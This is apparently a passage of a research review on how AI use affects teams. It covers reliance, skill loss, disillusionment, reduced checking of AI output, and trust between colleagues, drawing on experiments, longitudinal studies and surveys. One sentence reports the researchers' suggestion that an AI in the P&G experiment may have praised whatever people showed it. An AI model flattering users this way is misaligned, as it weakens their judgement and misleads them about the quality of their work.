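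Every five to seven minutes, an "AI Puzzle Master" gave the teams a clue. It was a set of recordings and could not respond to the teams. Half the teams got helpful clues, for example that the octopus rule involved the separation between the gems. The other half got useless or misleading clues, for example that the rule involved the gems' size. Within each half, some teams heard a human voice and others a robotic one.

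Because the symbols had no standard names, the researchers could track whether teams picked up the AI's vocabulary. If a team that had been calling the stones "diamonds" switched to "gems" right after the AI used that word in a clue, while its names for everything else stayed the same, the clue was probably the reason. Using this comparison across all the teams, the researchers found that a clue raised the use of the AI's terms for the main parts of the puzzle by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 15 points when the clues were helpful and the voice was human, and about zero when the clues were unhelpful and the voice was robotic.

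Teams also talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned. This is to be expected, since people have to discuss a clue to decide whether it is any good, but it can hurt a team in ways that the usual measures of over-reliance miss. If a team discusses the size of the gems for five minutes and then rejects the idea, it has not over-relied on the AI by either the final-answer or the changed-answer measure. It has still lost five of its 40 minutes, and someone may have had a better idea that they never got round to mentioning.

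Most participants did not trust the AI much, and 77% did not see it as a member of the team. Riedl and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI's influence was largely unconscious. That may be true of its effect on vocabulary, but the shift in attention could have been deliberate, because a team can choose to discuss a clue from a source it distrusts. The differences between the combinations of voice and clues are uncertain, because each combination had only five teams.

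The puzzle experiment first appeared in *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024). The newer version of the paper adds an experiment with a real chatbot, which tested whether an AI's words stay with people after they stop using it. In this experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to be either warm or formal. Each participant then discussed the work with an interviewer for about five minutes, without the AI.

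To measure the chatbot's influence, the researchers counted how many words in each remark had also appeared in messages from the participant's own chatbot. They then repeated the count for the same remark using messages from a chatbot of the other style. On average, a remark shared 3.00 words with the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about one extra word for every five remarks.

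Before and after using the chatbot, participants also wrote down how they thought a customer service team should handle complaints. Their answers did not become significantly more similar to those of other people who had used the same style of chatbot. The answers were short, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the experiment gives better evidence that people start to use an AI's words than that they adopt its way of thinking.

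### Silent checking and the value of discussion

Transcripts don't record the checks people make silently. Suppose an AI tells a team that a supplier's contract runs until June. One member opens the contract, confirms the date and types "ok", while another types "ok" without looking. Only the second has used the AI uncritically, but the transcript shows the same reply from both. Researchers who count only discussion as checking will underestimate how much checking goes on, especially among experts, who can often judge a claim at a glance.

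Asking people afterwards whether they checked is unreliable, since pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiments remembered seeing confirming instrument readings that had never been there. Researchers would do better to record which documents people open and to collect private answers before and after the AI's contribution. If a member's private answer already matched the AI's, her "ok" may mean only that she agreed. If she changed her answer without asking a question or opening a document, she more likely deferred.

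The opposite problem arises when people consult an AI privately. In the California and puzzle experiments, everyone in the team could see or hear the AI. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, points out that shared output can become common ground when members can respond to it and see each other's responses. At work, a team member may ask a chatbot in another window and paste the answer into the team's chat as her own. The idea then appears in the transcript as hers, and her colleagues may not know to question it as an AI's answer.

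Less discussion also doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning. A team may talk less because its members have stopped thinking, or because the AI has already answered a simple question. More discussion doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In Zercher and colleagues' hiring experiment, the teams with the partly informed chatbot talked more but did no better than teams without AI.

Dowell and colleagues found that people's conversational roles, as measured by GCA, were related to how well students and groups performed. But they developed the method on conversations between people. Low newness might be a sign that a student has nothing to contribute, but it might be harmless in an AI that the team has asked to read back its list. To learn which patterns of talk go with over-reliance, researchers would need to give teams some wrong advice, record the discussion and compare the teams that caught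 the mistake with those that didn't.

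## Studies that follow the same teams for weeks or years

No study appears to have measured enthusiasm, dependence and disillusionment in the same teams. Two studies from 2026 come close, one of hospital staff and one of students building software. In both, people relied on AI more and more and grew unhappy about it, but many kept relying on it. Other long studies cover only one or two of the steps, and some found changes that don't fit the sequence.

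### The two closest matches

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 specialists and administrators for a year after their North American hospital group introduced RadPlan, an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer. On a treatment planning team, a doctor directs the treatment, a physicist adjusts the machines, and a dosimetrist works out a plan that hits the tumour and spares healthy tissue.

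At first, planning became 15% faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff reported more confidence. But they also began to check less. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two once she had seen the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without AI. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan by hand, it took them longer than it used to.

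That exercise is the closest thing to a test of dependence in these long studies. But it was informal, and the paper gives no times, so the comparison may rest on people's memories of how fast they used to be. The study also had no comparison group working without RadPlan.

The evidence for disillusionment is weaker still. Ehsan and colleagues describe a change in how staff felt about themselves and their jobs, not a failure that made them lose faith in RadPlan. Early on, staff called the system a "teammate" or an "assistant", and later they worried about becoming "button-pushers". One physicist said he sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI. He had lost confidence in his own judgement, which is almost the opposite of losing faith in the system.

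The progression that Ehsan and colleagues describe, from optimism to fading skills to a crisis of professional identity, is also less certain than it looks. They based it partly on comic strips that participants drew, and they combined frames by different people into a single story, so any one person or team may not have gone through all of it. Readers can't easily trace individuals through the year either, because some quotations must be mislabeled (the paper quotes a physicist numbered 14 but lists only 12). During the year, the researchers also added a display that showed how colleagues had handled the AI's suggestions, which may have changed what happened next.

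In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 software students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams of four or five. The course encouraged them to use AI. Some described a spiral in which they let the AI make design decisions, then let it write code they could no longer judge, and got stuck in their own program, which they didn't understand. They then needed the AI even more to get unstuck.

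These students felt ashamed, frustrated and cut off from their own work. One compared the AI to a new friend who seems really smart but turns out to have been manipulating you, which roughly covers all three steps. They still needed the AI after losing faith in it. If nobody in a team understands the login code an AI wrote, for example, the team will have to go back to the AI when the login breaks, however little they trust it.

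Other students kept control of their projects or regained it during the semester. Their accounts suggest that relaxed deadlines helped, along with a lecture and lab on working with AI.

The researchers held their focus groups after the last phase of the project, when students already knew how things had turned out, and people tend to tell a tidier story in hindsight. Surveys during the semester could have corrected for this, but their multiple-choice questions did not detect the loss of judgement, which showed only in what students wrote or said in their own words. Cassee and colleagues conclude that researchers need better questionnaires. But the change may also have been less common or less severe than the most vivid accounts suggest.

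### Does dependence grow with use?

Many students in *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?*, a much shorter study, also described growing dependence. The 22 participants were taking a design history course in Shenzhen, China, and held three debates over four weeks. Two teams of five took part in each debate. Each team had ten minutes to prepare and one laptop on which it could use ChatGPT 3.5.

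One student said ChatGPT gave so many answers at once that his team skipped the thinking. Another said a closing speech, which should have summed up the team's discussion, had turned into reading from the AI's script. A third thought debaters were listening less to their opponents because they were busy with what the AI had written.

These accounts are believable, but the study can't show that dependence grew over the four weeks. The three debates had ten places each, so the 22 students took part in fewer than one and a half debates on average. The researchers formed new teams for each debate, so they did not follow any team from one debate to the next. The six teams sent ChatGPT only 59 messages, about ten per team, which gave students very little chance to lose a skill through using it. The evidence on dependence comes from interviews, and no group debated without AI for comparison. The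 researchers acknowledge that the novelty of ChatGPT may have affected the results.

The single laptop also made most members depend on the student who usually operated it. That student decided which parts of the AI's answers to pass on and sometimes mixed in their own ideas. The others might not have known what the operator left out. One operator noticed that his teammates had started to rely on him more.

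Some students seem to have relied on ChatGPT less after finding that it gave wrong answers to specific questions, such as who had said a particular quotation. One recalled that "later on, we didn't trust AI as much" and that they had used it less. This fits the definition of disillusionment quite well. It would support the whole sequence from dependence to disillusionment if the same team had earlier become dependent on ChatGPT, but the paper does not show that it had.

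Records of conversations are better evidence of change than interviews, although they usually cover individuals rather than teams. In the four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the last week, while signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. The researchers interpret this as a shift from questioning the AI to passively accepting its answers. But the change is small, and agreeing more often can be sensible if the AI is usually right.

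A few weeks of daily use does not always make people feel more dependent on AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 89 people were asked to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, mainly to talk about personal matters. Participants grew more attached to the chatbot, but their self-reported dependence did not measurably increase. Emotional conversations are very different from teamwork, so the result may not hold for teams.

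### Do teams lose faith in an AI teammate?

A five-week experiment by Nixon and colleagues provides the clearest evidence on how teams' opinions of an AI change. Seventeen teams of American undergraduates worked with a chatbot called Alex Ivy in weekly text chats of about ten minutes. The teams kept the same members throughout, and 48 students agreed to let the researchers use their data.

Alex decided when to join in. In nine teams it played a "cognitive" role, asking what-if questions when the group agreed too quickly. In the other eight it played a "supportive" role, inviting quiet members to speak and pointing out contributions that others had ignored. The supportive version was not allowed to propose solutions or judge ideas.

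Students' trust in AI before the experiment predicted neither how helpful they found Alex nor how their ratings changed. This does not support the idea that early enthusiasm leads to disappointment, because the students who trusted AI most at the start should then have lowered their ratings most. Ratings went up in sessions when Alex said more and down when it said less.

As Nixon and colleagues conclude, students continually adjusted their opinions to the AI's behaviour, but they were responding to how much Alex said rather than how good its contributions were. Students might also have given high ratings to an AI that talked a lot and was often wrong, at least until someone noticed the mistakes.

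Students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet their opinion of their own teamwork improved. When asked whether members combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements, teams with the supportive version gave lower ratings than the other teams at the start and higher ratings by the end.

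The encouragement may have slowly worked, or, as Nixon and colleagues also suggest, students may have bonded over an irritating teammate. The teams that found Alex least helpful improved most, which fits the second explanation, but with only 17 teams the researchers could not separate this pattern from the effect of Alex's role. Either way, a low opinion of an AI teammate doesn't necessarily mean the team is getting worse.

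The results come from four sessions. Nixon and colleagues left out the third because of a technical fault and the sixth because its task instructions were much longer. They also revised Alex after the first session, partly because it seemed to contribute too little. They point out that both versions changed at the same time, so the comparison remained fair. But if the revision improved the supportive version more, it could explain part of that version's rise from a low start.

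The survey after each session included an index called "AI dependency risk", which might have shown whether students felt more dependent over time. The paper reports no results for this index, so the experiment provides no evidence on the second step. It also can't show whether teams would have chosen to use Alex less, because Alex joined the chat whether they wanted it or not.

Nixon and colleagues cite 2024 work by Schmutz and colleagues suggesting that trust in AI teammates often declines with experience because people overestimate them at first. In the virtual spacecraft experiment, however, trust rose.

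### Using AI less and checking it less

People can use AI less for reasons other than disillusionment. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 96 students at Virginia Tech after each of six assignments in a data analysis course, three of them individual homework and three of them milestones in a team project.

| Deadline | Assignment | Students who said they used AI |
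|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Individual | 82.3% |
| 24 October | Individual | 85.4% |
| 24 October | Team (no coding) | 39.6% |
| 7 November | Team | 75.0% |
| 14 November | Individual | 84.4% |
| 3 December | Team | 78.1% |

AI use was 42.7 percentage points lower at the first team milestone than on the first individual assignment. However, 85.4% of the same students used AI for individual homework due the same day as the milestone, so they had not given up on AI in general.

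Much of the drop probably came from the task, since teams only had to choose a topic, write research questions and find data for the first milestone. AI use recovered when the later milestones required coding, but it stayed a little below the level for individual work. Nizamani and colleagues suggest that teams may not yet have settled who was responsible for what, and that some students may feel uncomfortable using AI in front of others. Members may also divide the work so that not everybody has a task that calls for AI.

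Students also tested AI-written code less in teams than on individual assignments, with the reported figure falling from 33.2% to 13.8%. The paper describes these figures as shares of students, but 33.2% seems to be a share of all the checking methods students ticked. Elsewhere, the paper gives 54.6% as the average share of students who ran tests on individual assignments.

The comparison is clearer when limited to occasions when students had used AI. They ran tests on 59.5% of those occasions when working alone and on 20.5% when working in teams. The first milestone involved no code to test, but the paper's figures imply that excluding it would raise the rate for teams only to about 22%.

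Students can use AI less and also check its output less, because use depends on whether a student has a task that AI can help with, while checking depends on whether she thinks the result is her responsibility. Nizamani and colleagues suspect that diffusion of responsibility explains the drop in checking.

The most careful users may also have stopped using AI when they joined a team, which could explain part of the fall in testing but not all of it. Of 95 students, 18 mostly used AI when working alone but not in teams, while only three did the reverse. Students used AI on 242 occasions for individual work and 185 for team work. Even if students would have run tests on all 57 of the missing occasions, losing them would have lowered the testing rate only to 47%.

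Fewer students testing code doesn't necessarily mean that less code gets tested, though. Suppose four students each use AI for their homework and test the code it writes. They then form a team in which three of them write code with AI and one of those three tests all of it. AI use has fallen from 100% to 75%, and the share of AI users who run tests from 100% to 33%, but the team still tests all the AI-written code. The survey would give the same percentages if the tester had checked only her own part and the other two had assumed she was checking theirs. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to look at the code and the tests instead of asking each student what she did.

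The survey relied on students' own reports, and two of the researchers taught the course, although others on the research team analysed the answers. The study is still useful because it followed the same students as they moved back and forth between individual and team work. It shows that a fall in use can be temporary and limited to one kind of work.

Use can also fall because a project needs less of what AI provides. *Analysis of Student-LLM Interaction in a Software Engineering Project* (2025) reports a significant decline in use across three milestones among student teams with access to ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In eight of the teams, the number of AI-written pieces of code in their programs rose from 358 at the first milestone to 429 at the second and 462 at the third. These figures leave out code that teams accepted from AI and later removed. The teams were still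 adding AI-written code, but much more slowly. They may have become disappointed with it, or they may just have already had most of their programs.

### Disillusionment or adjustment?

*AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the longest study here, covering two years. It draws on interviews with 15 members of a software organisation in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and on second interviews with ten of them in early 2025. The organisation puts together remote teams for short projects, so people often work with colleagues they barely know.

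In 2023, interviewees hoped AI would help coordinate their teams. One wanted a system that would detect when a project was a week behind and ask whether to move the deadline. Another imagined a dashboard that showed when team members began communicating less, so that he could find out why. A product manager hoped AI would detect problems when a team went unusually quiet.

By 2025 these hopes had mostly not been met. People used AI to write code and documents, but largely on their own. One interviewee said it had not had a major impact on teamwork. The organisation had considered using AI to put teams together, but another interviewee said the technology "wasn't ready for us" because it couldn't handle relationships between people. Automatic meeting notes were convenient, but teams still sorted out misunderstandings by email or chat.

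Meanwhile, using AI had become normal. One interviewee would have been surprised to find anyone doing useful software work without it. Another said features that used to take a day to write now took about four hours, and that managers and colleagues had come to expect that speed. People cared less whether a colleague had used AI than whether she was open about it and could explain the result.

This looks more like adjustment than disillusionment. The interviewees trusted AI to write code but not to coordinate the project, and their use of it had grown. A disillusioned team might stop using AI even for work it does well, because failure in one area has damaged its trust in general.

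Xiao and colleagues explain the change through domestication theory, which describes how a new technology becomes ordinary as people fit it into their routines. Their explanation also fits work by Kobiella and colleagues, who contacted knowledge workers a year after an earlier study. According to Suh and colleagues' summary, these workers had moved from experimenting with language models to using them more selectively.

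There was some disappointment, but it is hard to say how much. Several interviewees already had doubts in 2023. One thought ChatGPT would not monitor teamwork effectively, and another warned that somebody could lose their job because of a misread signal. The interviewees also hoped for AI that could read a team's messages, code and deadlines together, but no such system existed yet, so they had little chance to see one fail. AI has improved a lot since early 2025, and people might now have a different view of how well it can coordinate a team.

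The second round of interviews also missed some of the people most likely to have been disappointed. Xiao and colleagues quote seven people on how AI might support teamwork, and four of them did not take part in 2025. These four included the person who had wanted the deadline reminder and the one who had imagined the dashboard.

The interviews do not establish dependence either. Interviewees said they needed AI to keep up with other people, which is different from being unable to work without it. A developer who can still write a feature in a day without AI has not lost any skill, but she may have no real choice about using AI if her manager expects the feature in four hours.

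### How far the studies support the three steps

How much people use AI is a poor measure of their enthusiasm when they can't easily refuse it. The course in Victoria encouraged students to use AI, the software workers felt they needed it to stay competitive, and Alex joined its teams' chats uninvited. A team in any of these settings could stop trusting its AI without using it less. Detecting disillusionment therefore requires measuring trust separately from use, and most of these studies did not do so repeatedly.

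The studies also differ in what they could have detected. Four weeks may be long enough for a team to become annoyed by an AI's mistakes, but a professional skill could take months to fade. The hospital study lasted long enough for skills to fade but didn't measure them precisely. The student experiment had repeated measurements but lasted only five weeks.

| Study | Duration | Direction of use | Direction of trust | Steps it supports |
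|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* | 4 weeks | Unclear; one student reported a fall | Fell after errors, according to some students | Dependence and disillusionment, weakly and not in the same team |
| Nixon and colleagues | 5 weeks | Not measured | No steady decline; helpfulness ratings varied with how much the AI said | None |
| Nizamani and colleagues | About 10 weeks | Fell at the first team milestone, then partly recovered | Not measured | None |
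| Cassee and colleagues | One semester | Reliance deepened for some; others kept or regained control | Fell in some accounts | Dependence and disillusionment, with a hint of early enthusiasm |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 1 year | Reliance rose | Not measured repeatedly; some staff lost confidence in themselves | Enthusiasm and, less firmly, dependence |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2 years | Rose | Stayed low for coordination | Early hopes, followed by adjustment |

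## Field experiments and surveys in workplaces

The long studies of hospital staff and software workers had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how those people would have done without AI. A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, which makes a fair comparison possible. Surveys and interviews lack this random assignment, but they can cover months of ordinary work, while the main randomised experiment on AI in company teams lasted one day.

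### A day with AI at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested a generative AI tool on employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Their paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, appeared in *Organization Science* and analysed 791 professionals. An earlier version (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 776.

Participants spent a day in an online workshop working on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair consisted of a commercial specialist and someone from research and development, who met on a video call. Those with AI had an hour of training and then used a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Everyone had to write down five ideas, choose one and develop it into a proposal. Experts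 then scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or whether they had used AI.

The table shows how quality and emotions differed from those of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread).

| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone, with AI | Pair, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
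| Share of proposals in the top 10% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
| Change in positive emotions | 0 | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Change in negative emotions | 0 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

AI raised the scores of people who worked alone by about 9.6%, to about the level of pairs without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also reported in the earlier version that individuals with AI took 16.4% less time.

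The benefit for pairs is less certain. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI produced significantly more top proposals than people working alone without AI, but not significantly more than pairs without AI. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that AI can substitute for a colleague on this kind of task than that it improves the work of two people who already have different expertise.

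Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, which could have impressed the experts or made them suspect that AI was involved. But among proposals written without AI, longer ones did not score higher. The first five ideas were also better with AI, so the improvement was not just in the writing.

Commercial specialists working alone without AI tended to propose commercial solutions, and R&D specialists technical ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. Employees who did not usually develop new products also benefited from AI. Working alone with it, they scored about as well as pairs without AI in which at least one person did such work regularly.

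This helps a company that can't get the right two people into a meeting. It could also weaken a team's knowledge of who knows what, because a commercial specialist who gets technical ideas from an AI has less reason to find out which chemist to ask. The experiment could not test this. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ask whether people who use AI this way develop new expertise or just gain access to existing knowledge.

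Participants answered questionnaires about their emotions before and after the task. Those with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and a larger fall in anxiety, frustration and distress, than people working alone without it. The questionnaires measured mood, not how the two members of a pair felt about each other, so the results don't contradict the California experiment in which students with a talkative AI teammate felt less valued.

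### How much AI text people kept

The researchers compared the final proposals with the AI's output and counted a sentence as the AI's if it was at least 90% similar to text in that output. They excluded sentences that participants had first written in their own prompts. Many individuals and pairs submitted proposals in which more than 75% of the sentences came from the AI. Others kept no AI text and seem to have used the tool only for brainstorming or to check their ideas.

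The amount of AI text people kept doesn't show whether they over-relied on it, because the text may have been good and nobody knows which of the AI's suggestions were wrong. People whose proposals consisted entirely of AI sentences sent an average of 23.9 prompts, compared with 18.7 for everyone who kept at least some AI text, so they evidently weren't just copying the first answer. But the number of prompts doesn't show how much thought went into them, since someone could send ten prompts that only ask for a more exciting version.

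Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that proposals written with AI resembled each other more than proposals written without it, though less than proposals GPT-4o produced from the instructions alone. Participants had therefore added something of their own. The similarity could still be a problem for a company that collects proposals from many teams in the hope of finding an unusual one.

Surveys give a more flattering picture of how people use AI output. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of AI users said they treated it as a starting point and not a final answer. This may be compatible with the results at Procter & Gamble, because a person can review a sentence carefully and still leave it unchanged. But respondents may have overstated how careful they are, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells AI assistants.

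The best sign of weaker judgement in the experiment is how participants chose between the five ideas. Pairs without AI chose the idea that the experts rated highest about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised whatever people showed it, or that people found it harder to judge ideas they had not fully worked out themselves. They also note that participants may not have used AI for this step.

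An example with invented scores shows how much a decline in judgement can matter. Suppose a pair without AI has five ideas worth 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. If it picks the best one half the time and otherwise picks at random from the rest, its choice is worth 6.75 points on average. AI makes every idea one point better, but the pair now picks the best one only 37% of the time. Its choice is then worth about 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.75 if its judgement had not declined. The pair still does better with AI, but it loses about a third of the possible gain. In the experiment, the ideas people chose with AI were also better overall.

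### Why one day may capture only the enthusiasm

The participants had good reasons to be enthusiastic. They had signed up for a programme to improve their AI skills, had just had an hour of training, and would get to present their proposals to business leaders if theirs were among the best. Those whose expectations of using AI in future rose the most also reported the largest improvements in mood. This fits the first step of the hypothesised sequence, though people in a good mood may simply give more optimistic answers.

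The collaboration lasted only one day, which was too short for most of the likely disappointments to occur. An AI-assisted proposal might turn out six months later to be too expensive to manufacture, or its author might struggle to defend it to engineers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that this format leaves out long-running coordination and repeated rework. The pairs were also newly formed, so they had not yet developed habits of asking each other for help, which AI might have disrupted.

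The study design could not reveal dependence either. Nobody used the AI for long enough to lose a skill, and the researchers did not take it away afterwards to see how people managed.

A longer trial might also have produced better results, because most participants had little experience of writing prompts. So might newer models, which are much more capable than GPT-4. Despite their enthusiasm, people with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposal to be in the top 10%. Their proposals were better on average, but they may have felt that the work was not entirely theirs.

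Four of the study's eleven authors worked at Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the Harvard institute that several of the others belonged to. Because assignment was random and the experts did not know who had used AI, these ties could not easily have affected the scores, but they could have influenced which questions the researchers asked.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An older experiment suggests that good AI can make people less careful. In Dell'Acqua's 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. Some had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time. Those with AI knew in advance how accurate theirs was.

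Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that recruiters who check a recommendation catch 80% of errors and never change a correct answer. If they check 20% of the recommendations from an AI that is 85% accurate, they will make 87.4% of decisions correctly. If they check 70% of the recommendations from an AI that is 75% accurate, they will make 89% correctly. Recruiters using the more accurate AI would only have to check a third of its recommendations to match that.

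A recruiter who never checks a 99% accurate AI will be right 99% of the time, so a less accurate AI leads to better decisions only if people using the more accurate one reduce their checking by more than its extra accuracy justifies.

Dell'Acqua compared recruiters who had been told different things about their AI, not the same recruiters before and after they got used to it. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people make less effort when they expect good advice, but it can't show whether effort falls over time or whether colleagues would have caught one another's mistakes.

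Later experiments have tested parts of the idea. In Jones and colleagues' study, students who received feedback were much more likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI with a perfect record than from one with a terrible record. Lower effort could also explain the poorer choice of ideas at Procter & Gamble, but the researchers did not compare better and worse AI. Neither study tested the most surprising part of the recruiter result, that people can make better decisions with a worse AI.

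Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which overall team performance declined even when the AI was better than people at a particular task. They attribute the decline to lower trust and poor coordination, not to people following the AI too readily.

### Asking AI before colleagues

A survey published in October 2026 looked at what happens to relationships between colleagues. BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States. Kate Niederhoffer and four co-authors reported the results in *Harvard Business Review*, in an article called *Team Dynamics Weaken When Employees Turn to AI Instead of Colleagues*. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) gives the main percentages:

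- 83% said AI took the place of a teammate when they needed quick information.
- 37% said it took the place of a teammate for a routine conversation or check-in.
- 20% said they habitually went to AI rather than to their colleagues.
- 49% said teammates came to them less often because those teammates asked AI first.

The last two figures could both be accurate, because one person who stops asking questions can affect several colleagues. If 20% of workers habitually ask AI first and each person has four teammates, about 59% of people will have at least one such teammate. However, people usually can't see why a colleague has stopped asking them things, so some of the 49% may have blamed AI for a change that had another cause, such as the colleague learning the job.

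*AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes an article's central claim that as people turned to AI more, "their trust in each other and their ability to coordinate seemed to erode". Werdmuller puts the decline at 20% or more. But the finding is a correlation between asking AI and trusting colleagues less, which can arise in several ways.

Asking AI instead of colleagues may well reduce trust within a team, because small questions are one way people get to know each other. But low trust could also lead people to ask AI. Someone whose colleagues are slow to reply, or make him feel stupid for asking, has a good reason to ask a chatbot instead. The article mentions fear of judgement and reluctance to impose as reasons for avoiding colleagues.

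A third factor could also affect both AI use and trust in colleagues. Suppose 500 workers are in remote teams, where 50% trust their colleagues, and another 500 are in offices, where 80% do. Remote workers find it harder to get a colleague's attention, so 36% of them habitually ask AI first, compared with 4% of office workers. Even if AI has no effect on anyone's trust, only 53% of the people who habitually ask AI first will trust their colleagues, compared with 68% of everyone else, a relative difference of 22%.

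Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as remote work. To test whether asking AI reduces trust, they could randomly select some teams and have them spend two months taking certain questions to a colleague before asking AI, while the other teams carried on as usual. They would measure trust in both groups before and after.

The survey also has a commercial sponsor, BetterUp, which sells employers a staff development platform and advertises it as a way to turn spending on AI into better performance. Evidence that AI weakens teams could help BetterUp sell the platform. The survey may still be right, but the sponsorship is a reason to want a replication by researchers with no commercial interest in the result.

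Some experimental evidence suggests that AI use can also lower supervisors' trust in employees. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work. They trusted employees who had not used AI 68% of the time and those who had 24% of the time.

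In the experiments, AI use reduced supervisors' trust in the employees who used it, not those employees' trust in their colleagues. This loss might be smaller when a supervisor has known someone for years and can read the report. Supervisors may also react differently where AI use has become normal, as it had at the software organisation that Xiao and colleagues followed. But if employees expect to lose their supervisors' trust, some will hide their AI use, and their colleagues won't know which work needs extra checking.

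Tangermann also reports that the head of a technology recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages after employees flooded her with them. This is a kind of disillusionment, but she seems to have lost patience with how her staff used AI rather than faith in its abilities. A few such anecdotes can't show how common the reaction is.

### What software and product teams say

Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026) interviewed 13 software professionals from four teams at four companies in February 2026 for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity*. The participants ranged from two interns to a quality assurance lead with 26 years of experience.

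Several participants described less contact with colleagues. One intern said that they now asked AI for advice instead of colleagues and worked mostly alone. A test team lead with 14 years of experience thought people used to learn more from exchanging experiences about code, and no longer saw much of that exchange. The other intern thought asking AI basic questions helped by saving senior colleagues time and energy. Both views could be right, since a question that interrupts a senior developer may also show her that an intern has misunderstood the project.

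Some interviewees also described depending on AI. One software engineer worried that losing it would drastically reduce their productivity, and another feared forgetting how to work without it. The quality assurance lead no longer trusted work done without AI, and after 26 years in the profession, inexperience is unlikely to explain that loss of confidence. These people had not necessarily lost any ability.

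In one interview, a tech lead with 14 years of experience mentioned something from nearly every stage of the hypothesised sequence. The tech lead said that AI had given the team the confidence to take on more responsibility, and that using it for everything had "almost become an addiction". The tech lead also felt unneeded and isolated from colleagues. Enthusiasm, dependence and unhappiness can evidently occur together rather than in sequence. The unhappiness in this case came partly from the AI doing so much of the work, not from its failures.

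Other frustrations did involve failures. One engineer compared dealing with an AI that hallucinates (makes things up) to "talking to a wall". Interviewees also complained about long-winded answers and suggestions that ignored the context of their project. But they described these as annoyances with tools they still used, and the interviews do not establish that their trust fell.

AI was sometimes used during conversations instead of replacing them. The same engineer described group discussions in which somebody interrupts to open a chatbot and "see what it says". This could introduce an option nobody had considered or end an argument too early, as in the chatroom groups that used a model's prediction as a tiebreaker. Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed people individually and did not observe their meetings, so it is unclear which happened more often.

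Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, interviewed 22 designers, engineers, product managers and others in May and June 2025. They asked about vibe coding, in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. Interviewees valued its speed and that it let people who could not program build a prototype. They also complained of unreliable code, difficult debugging and "pseudo productivity", and worried about relying on AI too much.

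Li and colleagues conclude that vibe coding can widen the gap between people who understand what the AI produces and people who depend on it. A designer who can read code may learn from the AI's version, while one who can't has to trust it or ask an engineer to check it, which gives the engineer extra work even though the tool was meant to save time. But many interviewees used vibe coding mainly for personal projects or early prototypes, where mistakes do less damage than in a finished product.

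Li and colleagues recruited people who had used AI tools hands-on for work or a substantial side project, and Ribeiro and colleagues required active or recent use. These criteria would have excluded anyone who had given up on AI early or refused to try it. The interviews may therefore underestimate disillusionment, although people with strong feelings about AI, good or bad, may also have been more willing to talk.

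Mayer and Schwehn (2025) reached similar conclusions outside software in *Moving Beyond Task Efficiency*, a case study of a large industrial corporation based on interviews, observation and internal documents. They found that generative AI made some tasks more efficient, but that teams also had problems with learning, communication and too much information.

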